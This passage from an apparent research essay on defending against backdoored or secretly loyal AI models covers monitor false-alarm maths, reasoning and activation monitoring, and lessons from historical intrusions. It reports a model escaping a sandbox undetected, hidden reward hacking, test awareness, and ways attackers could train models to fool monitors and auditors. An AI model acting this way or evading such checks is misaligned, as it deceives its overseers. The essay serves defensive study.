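In this example it is about 0.1%. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert, checking them all takes 83,000 hours, or a year's work for about 40 people.

The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection around 2000. In one of his examples, attacks leave traces in 20 out of a million computer records. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that catches every trace can wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do.

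The same is true of the AI monitor. Raising its sensitivity from 99% to 100% would find only ten more bad cases. Lowering the false positive rate makes far more difference:

| False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 10 million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 990 | 1 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 990 | 100,000 | About 1 in 100 |
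| 0.0001% | 990 | 1,000 | About 1 in 2 |

One monitor that Anthropic already uses falls near the top of this table. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude, the company's model, assesses each conversation right after it responds. At a 1% false positive rate, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Claude also gives each conversation a priority score, so reviewers can start with the worst instead of reading everything. Zhang and colleagues say the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

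The system is meant to catch users who misuse the model, and would be much less trustworthy against a backdoor, because the model making the assessment is the one that might be compromised. An attacker could train it to report that nothing is wrong. A separate model would be safer but would need more compute, because it would have to read the conversation from the beginning, while the original model has already processed it.

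An operator can also send every alert to a second monitor. If that monitor has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, it would reduce the million false alerts to about 1,000 and keep 980 of the true ones, so about half of the remaining alerts would be real. But monitors often make similar mistakes, because the same unusual conversation may trigger both. If the second monitor wrongly confirmed 10% of the false alerts, 100,000 would remain.

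### Pooling alerts and keeping logs

An operator can learn more from many alerts together than from each one separately. Suppose 10,000 customers each use the model 100,000 times, and the monitor has a false positive rate of 0.1%. Each customer will have about 100 false alerts. If all 1,000 bad cases affect the same customer, that customer will have about 1,090 alerts, and the operator will notice at once, even without being able to tell which alerts are real.

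The method also works for smaller attacks. If the backdoor activates 50 times, the targeted customer will have about 150 alerts. The chance that any of the 10,000 customers would reach that number by bad luck is about 2%.

Real customers vary more than this. A security company that asks for examples of malicious code might have ten times as many false alerts as a bakery, so the operator would have to compare each customer with its own past or with similar customers. Pooling by customer also fails if the backdoor acts once against each of 1,000 customers. The operator might then find a pattern by grouping the alerts by subject, country or programming language, but would have to try several groupings, which again increases false alarms. The operator could also concentrate on likely targets, as investigators of Pegasus did.

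Once somebody has found a trigger, searching stored logs for it produces almost no false positives if it is an exact, unusual phrase. The operator can also run a new monitor on old conversations or create matched prompts from them. For example, if a customer suspects that the model gives it weaker code, the operator can replace the customer's name in a few hundred stored requests, run both versions and compare the results.

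These methods reduce users' privacy. People discuss illnesses and legal problems with AI models, and companies give them unpublished code. A reviewer who reads every alert in the example would read roughly a thousand harmless conversations for each bad one. Anyone who broke into a store of old conversations could read all of them, and a court or government could order the company that stores them to hand them over.

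Pooling is less intrusive than storing everything, because the operator can count alerts per customer without keeping the conversations. But the counts can show only that something may be wrong, and someone needs the text to find out what. As a compromise, each customer could keep its own logs and share them only if its count looks suspicious. This works only if customers keep the logs, which individual users are unlikely to do.

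### Monitoring what a model writes

Many AI models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision and writing out their reasoning as they go. Developers typically have another AI model monitor an agent's actions, reasoning or both, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Written reasoning exposed Grok's focus on Musk, but it may become less informative as models improve. In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

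One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the research, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

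AISI also tested a monitor that saw a model's actions but not its reasoning, as models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to disguise or takes a lot of reasoning.

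A simple backdoor may need no reasoning. If training has taught a coding assistant to leave out a security check whenever it sees a certain company's name, the assistant can do so without planning it, and its reasoning may contain nothing suspicious. A broad secret loyalty is probably easier to detect by reading the model's reasoning, since the model has to work out who would benefit and what to do about it.

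Developers can also make written reasoning less useful by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. By the end, the model mentioned reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring of its work) 61% less often, but signs of reward hacking in its answers rose by 26%. The share of cases in which it reward hacked without saying so rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning reward hacking about as often as before.

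An attacker could apply such pressure on purpose. Xue and colleagues trained their assistants to give innocent reasons for each step. On a matched set of logs, the inspectors did far worse when they could read those reasons than when they saw only the prompts and answers.

### Monitoring internal activity

A monitor that reads a model's activations does not depend on what the model writes. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's researchers consider such monitors more urgent now that models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

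Some of these monitors look for one known kind of behaviour. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by the company Goodfire, reports that models show a clear internal signal when they exploit flaws in their scoring, and that Goodfire's probes can detect it in real time. But a probe for reward hacking might not detect a backdoor, because a model that weakens one company's code may not show this signal.

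Anthropic has also developed a more general tool that translates activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together:

1. The first model receives a set of activations and writes a description of them.
2. The second model sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the original activations.
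3. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction is close to the original.

The description therefore has to contain much of the information in the activations. When Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it found cases where the model believed that someone was testing it but its output did not mention this. AI agents with the tool also did better in a test of auditing a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without access to that model's training data.

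However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so a description can sound plausible and still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore check their findings with other methods. The tool also needs another language model to write each description, so running it on a billion conversations takes a lot of compute.

The activation monitor may be more practical as a second check on conversations that a monitor using less compute has already flagged. It examines activations, so it might make different mistakes from a monitor that reads the text, and therefore remove more of the false alarms.

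## How tampered models differ from hacked networks

The table shows how narrowly the attacks and hidden behaviours described so far acted, and how each came to light.

| Case | What it acted on | What exposed it | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast16, about 2005 | Simulations of uranium under extreme compression | Its name in a leaked NSA tool | A researcher at SentinelOne |
| Stuxnet, 2007–2010 | Equipment arranged like the plant at Natanz | Crashing computers | VirusBlokAda |
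| Gauss, 2012 | Computers with particular folder names | An encrypted block, still unread | Kaspersky |
| Juniper firewalls, 2012–2015 | Traffic readable only with a secret number | A code review | Juniper |
| Pegasus, 2016 | Chosen people's phones | Suspicious text messages | Ahmed Mansoor, a target |
| ASUS, 2018 | More than 600 addresses among perhaps a million computers | A search for code hidden in legitimate programs | Kaspersky |
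| SolarWinds, 2020 | About 100 of up to 18,000 recipients | An unfamiliar phone on an employee's account | FireEye, a victim |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Commands signed with the attacker's key | A half-second delay | Andres Freund |
| Notepad++, 2025 | Users the attackers picked on the server | Break-ins that seemed to start with the program | Victims and Kevin Beaumont |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Prompts on subjects sensitive in China | A comparison of 121 system prompts | CrowdStrike |
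| Grok 4, 2025 | Questions asking for its opinion on controversies | Searches visible on the screen | Users |

Stuxnet, XZ and SolarWinds were discovered by accident. The clearest exceptions are ASUS, Juniper and DeepSeek-R1, where somebody found the problem by searching or reviewing. Tampered weights don't have to crash or slow anything, so defenders of AI models should expect fewer such accidents. But defenders can also do things with a model that nobody can do with a hacked network.

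### Testing a copy

An intruder in a network can watch for other people on the same machines. According to The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries’ Hackers* (2018), NSA hackers run scripts on the computers they break into to check for other countries' hackers. The instruction for one file was "UNKNOWN – PLEASE PULL BACK". The NSA worried that the other hackers might steal its tools or draw attention to the machine. An intruder who notices an investigation can also withdraw, or hide better.

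A model's weights are files, so anyone who holds them can copy them to an isolated computer and test them for years without the attacker knowing. Zetter reports that the malware Fast16 would not infect a computer that had any of 18 security products, but a model on an isolated computer can observe only its prompt, which the tester controls. An attacker can still train the model to look for signs of a test in the prompt. Customers who use a model over the internet, however, have no copy to examine.

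A backdoored model also need not contact its maker. Securelist's *DarkUniverse* describes spyware whose operators opened a separate online storage account for each victim, where they left commands and collected stolen files. They could change how often the program checked for commands, or tell it to uninstall itself. Someone who has poisoned a model's training usually has no such control. If a news report makes customers suspicious, the attacker cannot tell the model to stop for a few months unless it was trained to recognise such an order in a prompt. However, defenders also lack the kind of evidence, from servers and network traffic, that helped Citizen Lab trace Pegasus.

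A model with a broad secret loyalty may still need contact with whoever it secretly serves (its principal). *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on models that hide their goals, points out that the principal's interests change and the model has to learn of the changes. The model also has to recognise the principal, perhaps by a password, knowledge that only the principal should have, or writing style. The essay suggests that defenders could exploit this by impersonating the principal and watching what the model does. They would first have to guess who the principal is, and a good password would defeat a simple impersonation.

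Defenders can also rehearse the attack. Forethought proposes a contest in which a red team tries to train a model that passes a blue team's checks but misbehaves once in use. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise similar exercises, with intelligence agencies testing the developers' computer security and private companies trying to poison the models. Zetter reports that Stuxnet's makers also rehearsed, running a sabotage test in the United States in early 2006 and showing the results to President Bush, who then authorised the operation. They needed centrifuges for the test, but an AI developer already has the models, data and filters it would need. However, rehearsals test only the attacks that the red team thinks of, and mostly on models much smaller than the leading ones.

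### What attackers gain

Investigators can learn a lot from one copy of a conventional program. Symantec found that Fast16 contained 101 rules for recognising pieces of the engineering software it sabotaged. The rules were in groups covering up to ten versions of that software, and the attackers had added support for one older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers, puzzled by their results, had gone back to the older version and that the attackers had then targeted it too. The file therefore contained hints about how the victims had behaved 20 years earlier, as well as a timestamp of 30 August 2005.

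Zetter reports that SentinelOne's researchers found the file in 2019 but couldn't decipher it for years, until they used AI to work out what it did.

A model's weights contain no readable rules and no record of who changed them. Each training step overwrites the previous weights. Someone with an earlier copy can measure the difference but can't tell from it which employee or document caused the change. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that attackers do leave evidence where they enter the development process, such as access logs, stored data and code history. The developer holds all of this evidence, and a company that downloads an open model gets none of it.

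Scale may be the attacker's biggest advantage. The SolarWinds hackers had to work by hand inside each network they chose, which limited how many they could exploit. A backdoored model carries out the attack itself in every conversation where the trigger appears. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional 2028 attack, Chinese operatives have spent billions of dollars compromising one codebase after another. They then target a coding agent because a handful of such agents now write most American code.

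The damage is also harder to undo. A customer can delete a malicious update, but withdrawing a coding assistant does not remove the flaws it has written into customers' programs. In Banerjee and Aarne's story, the developer discovers the backdoor after nine months. By then nobody can tell which code is safe, so companies and the government have to rewrite years of work.

### Banerjee's five reasons for optimism

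In a May 2026 essay, Dave Banerjee, who wrote *AI Integrity* with Onni Aarne, gave five reasons for thinking that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than naturally arising misalignment, in which ordinary training gives a model goals that nobody intended.

A method for planting a loyalty might also provide a way to detect it. If defenders know the method, they can use it on their own models, study the traces it leaves and look for those traces in other models. Nobody can do this for misalignment that arises by itself, because there is no procedure to copy. Banerjee adds that attackers will want to check whether the loyalty took hold, so they, at least, must be able to detect it.

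Banerjee calls this a weak claim, about what is possible rather than likely. The attacker's check is also much easier than the defender's, because an attacker who chose a password can confirm that it works with a single question, while a defender has to guess it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* notes that an attacker who knows the auditors' methods can keep revising the attack until the model passes.

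Banerjee's second reason is that defenders can monitor people instead of models. Planting a loyalty will be difficult, so Banerjee expects attackers to have an AI research system do most of the work. The attackers would have to give it specific instructions in ordinary language, and the developer could search its chat logs for those instructions. This should remain feasible even when AI systems become too capable for people to monitor well.

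Searching a company's logs for instructions to tamper with a model works only if the attacker uses the company's own system and cannot edit the logs. An outsider could prepare poisoned data on other computers with a different model, and a senior executive might be able to get messages deleted. The search would also raise false alarms, because safety researchers give very similar instructions when they build disloyal models for experiments.

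Third, Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are uncorrelated across companies. One attacker is unlikely to compromise every leading developer, so a government could give the same task to three companies' models and have them check each other's work. But misalignment might affect all three, because aligning a model is about equally hard for every company. Banerjee allows an exception if alignment is hard but possible, because one company might then succeed where others fail.

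But the companies may share a source of infection. They all train on public web pages and code, and some may buy examples or human ratings from the same suppliers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of three developers has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that all three are is 1 in 8,000. Adding a 1% chance that one poisoned source compromises all three raises the total to about 1%, roughly 80 times as high. Even a small shared risk can therefore be much larger than the chance that all the developers are compromised independently.

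*How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* describes an experiment in which Draganov and colleagues told one model to love the United Kingdom and had it give short answers to general questions. They removed every explicit reference to the country and trained models from other families on the answers. Those models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still came to favour the UK. Paraphrasing every answer with another model did not prevent this. The experiment passed on only a sentiment, which is far from a plan to serve someone's interests, but it shows that one poisoned dataset can affect unrelated models.

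Cross-checking is also difficult in practice, because three honest models will write three different programs for the same task, and reviewers have to tell a deliberate flaw from ordinary ones. Banerjee also concedes that the method fails if one company gets so far ahead that no comparable model exists, and thinks such a lead is more likely than not.

Banerjee's fourth reason is that defenders need to catch each attacker only once. A researcher caught planting a loyalty would lose the job, face prosecution and never work at a leading developer again. The company could then retrain the model with more confidence. Finding one misaligned model gives no such assurance, because the next training run may produce another for the same reasons.

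This is fairly convincing for employees but much less so for states. Banerjee accepts that state hackers are hard to remove from a network and rarely face trial, and argues only that identifying them raises their costs. American officials and security companies still disagree about whether Volt Typhoon has left the networks it entered. Exposure may also lead attackers to change tools instead of giving up. Securelist could not tell whether DarkUniverse's operators stopped because a leak exposed them or because they had switched to newer methods.

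Deterrence also depends on what the attacker hopes to gain. Suppose an attack brings a gain *G* if it succeeds and a loss *L* if someone catches the attacker, which happens with probability *p*. The attacker does better by not trying when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*

A 10% chance of being caught deters an attacker only if they would lose more than nine times as much if caught as they would gain if they succeeded. That may be true of an employee who wants money, but it is unlikely to be true of somebody who hopes to take over a country.

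Defenders also need to show that the loyalty was deliberate. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* warns that accidental loyalties, such as Grok's interest in Elon Musk's views, could help disguise deliberate ones. A model that favours its company's famous chief executive might have learned to do so in ordinary training. According to the essay, a loyalty is more incriminating if it seems designed to escape notice or if the principal rarely appears in the training data.

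Banerjee's last reason is that the list of possible principals is short. Auditors can test for loyalty to each one in turn, whereas an accidental goal could be almost anything. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also argues that specific principals give defenders a starting point.

A list also makes new tests possible. For example, auditors could train a copy of the model on text claiming that AIs loyal to a certain minister tend to have some harmless habit, then see whether the copy develops it. The essay on hidden goals suggests this but warns that a competent attacker would have trained the model against such obvious tests.

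The list may also leave out the right name. Banerjee's estimate covers people who could corrupt a model themselves, but an insider might do it for a relative, a business partner or a foreign official whom nobody suspects. The principal could also be a role, such as the US president, so that the loyalty passes to whoever holds the office. Or there might be no principal, if the attacker wanted to spread an ideology. The essay on hidden goals argues that this is unlikely, because few extremists can tamper with a leading model and because training a model to obey somebody is easier than giving it a whole worldview. In the audits by Lamerton and Roger, even auditors who had the right name rarely exposed the loyalty unless they also knew when it activated.

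Banerjee goes too far in calling defence against secret loyalties "strictly easier", because an attacker, unlike ordinary training, can study the auditors' methods and adapt to them. But the attacker also faces an alignment problem, since the model has to end up with exactly the intended goal. If alignment turns out to be very hard, an attacker could plant what looks like a loyalty and end up with a model that serves nobody. The most useful of Banerjee's reasons seem to be the short list of principals and the independence of different companies, as long as defenders check for shared data and do not treat the list as complete.

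### Loyalties without a trigger

Banerjee compares secret loyalties with misalignment, while *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, by Joe Kwon, compares them with ordinary backdoors and is less encouraging about detection. Both could be right, since a secret loyalty might be easier to find than an accidental goal but harder to find than a backdoor with a fixed trigger.

Kwon's main example is Neural Cleanse, a method for checking models that sort inputs into categories. For each category, it calculates the smallest change that would make the model assign other inputs to it. If most categories need a change to a large part of a picture but one needs only a small patch in the corner, that patch is probably a trigger, because a backdoor gives the model a shortcut to the attacker's chosen answer. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or the category beforehand.

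A model with a broad secret loyalty may have no such shortcut. It acts when it judges that doing so would help the principal and probably go unnoticed. It might act in one conversation but not in a similar one, and do something different each time, so no input reliably produces the same bad output. Some newer backdoors have triggers that vary or depend on meaning, but Kwon points out that the attacker still chose the behaviour in advance.

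Defenders of language models may lose less from this than Kwon's argument suggests. Similar searches already did badly on language models with fixed triggers, because they kept finding ordinary jailbreaks instead.

Kwon also thinks a loyalty has weaknesses that a simple backdoor lacks. The model has to consider its principal's interests repeatedly, including when it decides to do nothing, and this might leave traces in its internal activity. An auditor could check whether the model assigns noticeable probability to disloyal actions that it does not take. Kwon admits that such methods are still largely aspirational. If the loyalty needs a password, the traces may appear only after someone enters it.

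Kwon argues that a loyalty planted today would also have to reach later models to matter most, because the model in use when the stakes are highest will probably be a successor. To pass the loyalty on, the disloyal model has to influence the successor's training data, weights or instructions. Developers can watch those few places much more closely than everything else the model does, but they need monitoring systems that the model has not already corrupted.

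In the comments on the essay, the reader who thought loyalties should take little training imagined telling a model that it secretly serves the Chinese Communist Party and should act whenever someone mentions bluebells unexpectedly. The model would already know how a secret agent behaves and where bluebells would be out of place. It would also have read many texts by advertisers and propagandists who hide their aims. The reader cited an experiment in which researchers quickly trained a model to answer as Adolf Hitler on a certain cue, using only harmless biographical details that did not include his name.

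Kwon replied that playing a character on cue was much simpler than pursuing someone's interests in unfamiliar situations. Kwon acknowledged that an attacker might combine the two by first teaching the model about a fictional disloyal character and then training it to act like that character. The reader suggested training such models to find out.

If the reader is right, attackers need less poisoned data, so filters and auditors have fewer examples to find. But the bluebells are a trigger, and a loyalty that waits for a trigger again gives defenders something to search for, even if they can't predict what the model will do after it. The hardest case for a defender would be a loyalty that takes little data and needs no trigger, and neither Kwon nor the reader gives an example of one.

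### Operations that nobody exposed

The table at the start of this section includes only cases that somebody exposed, so it shows that certain detection methods have worked, but not how often they fail. A speed test led Freund to a backdoor, but nobody knows how many backdoors other speed tests have missed, so such tests might catch one in two or one in a thousand.

Exposed operations are probably not typical either. An attack is more likely to become public if it is careless, reaches many victims or hits a company with expert investigators. Several attackers in the table gave themselves away through side effects, but an attack with no side effects would have been less likely to appear in the table.

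Leaked files show some of what the public record misses. In 2017, the Shadow Brokers group published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, including scripts for detecting other countries' hackers. The Intercept reports that in 2013 the agency was tracking at least 45 state operations with these scripts, some of them possibly unknown to outside researchers. The NSA seems to have been tracking the tools of one group, Dark Hotel, in 2011, about three years before security companies discovered them. It usually needed only two to five indicators of compromise for each group.

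The scripts then helped others find operations they had missed. In 2018, Kaspersky used one of them to identify DarkUniverse, which had been active for at least eight years. The company recorded about 20 victims and believed the real number was much higher. The same leak revealed Fast16, 12 years after its makers compiled it.

Two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many operations are on neither. Suppose that public researchers know of 30 operations, the NSA's secret list has 45, and 15 are on both. The researchers have then found a third of the operations on the NSA's list. If they have also found a third of all operations, there are about 90 in total, and 30 are on neither list. This assumes that the lists are independent. In practice, a careless operation is likely to be on both and a careful one on neither, so the true total would be higher. The 30 and 15 are illustrative, because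 researchers have matched few of the NSA's entries with certainty.

Older operations that became public through leaks or official histories show how long a compromise can last. Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it and rigged its machines so they could read the messages. A Washington Post report, carried by the Daily Herald, says the company sold equipment to more than 120 countries over several decades, well into this century. The details come from a secret CIA history that journalists obtained.

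An informal agreement in the early 1950s let the NSA decide which countries got breakable cipher machines and which got secure ones, according to a document from the National Security Archive. A company that runs an AI model could favour or harm chosen customers in the same way, without shipping any hardware. Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring add in *Operation Rubicon* that Crypto AG's employees did not know who owned the company. An AI developer's staff might likewise not know about a backdoor that a few colleagues had planted.

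The Crypto AG operation also shows that suspicion is not enough to protect customers, because governments kept buying the company's machines despite it. Schneier (2020) points out in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that people had long known the company was weakening equipment for the Americans, and that the leaked history mainly added details.

From 1976, the KGB hid listening devices in 16 IBM electric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. The devices went undetected for eight years, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *1984* (2024). The online Crypto Museum says the operation ended after the French found a similar device in a teleprinter at one of their own embassies and warned the Americans, who shipped 11 tons of equipment home for examination. Each device was inside a hollow metal support, where an X-ray could find it but the naked eye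 and the detectors of the time could not.

The Americans had the right tool but no particular reason to use it on typewriters until the French warned them. Removing the machines also let the NSA examine them thoroughly, much as an auditor can examine a copy of a model. The NSA later published a history of the case, Maneki's *Learning from the Enemy*.

Leaked and declassified cases have their own bias. Agencies prefer to publish old cases and ones that reflect well on them, and leaks depend on what one person could copy. Many of these documents also come from the United States, so they reveal more about what Americans did and knew than about Chinese operations, for example. They show that some state operations went undetected for eight years or much longer, but they can't be used to estimate what share of all operations did.

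Experiments avoid this problem, because researchers who plant backdoors know how many their detector missed. Microsoft's scanner, for example, missed six of 47. But researchers' backdoors may be much easier to find than a state's. The table includes no case of a state deliberately planting a backdoor in an AI model, perhaps because no state has done so or because nobody has found one.

Developers could estimate how often their auditors miss backdoors by secretly including tampered models among the clean ones they give them to check. If the auditors found all of 20 planted backdoors, the developer could be 95% confident that they would miss at most about 14% of backdoors of the same kind. They might still miss a more skilful attacker's backdoors far more often.
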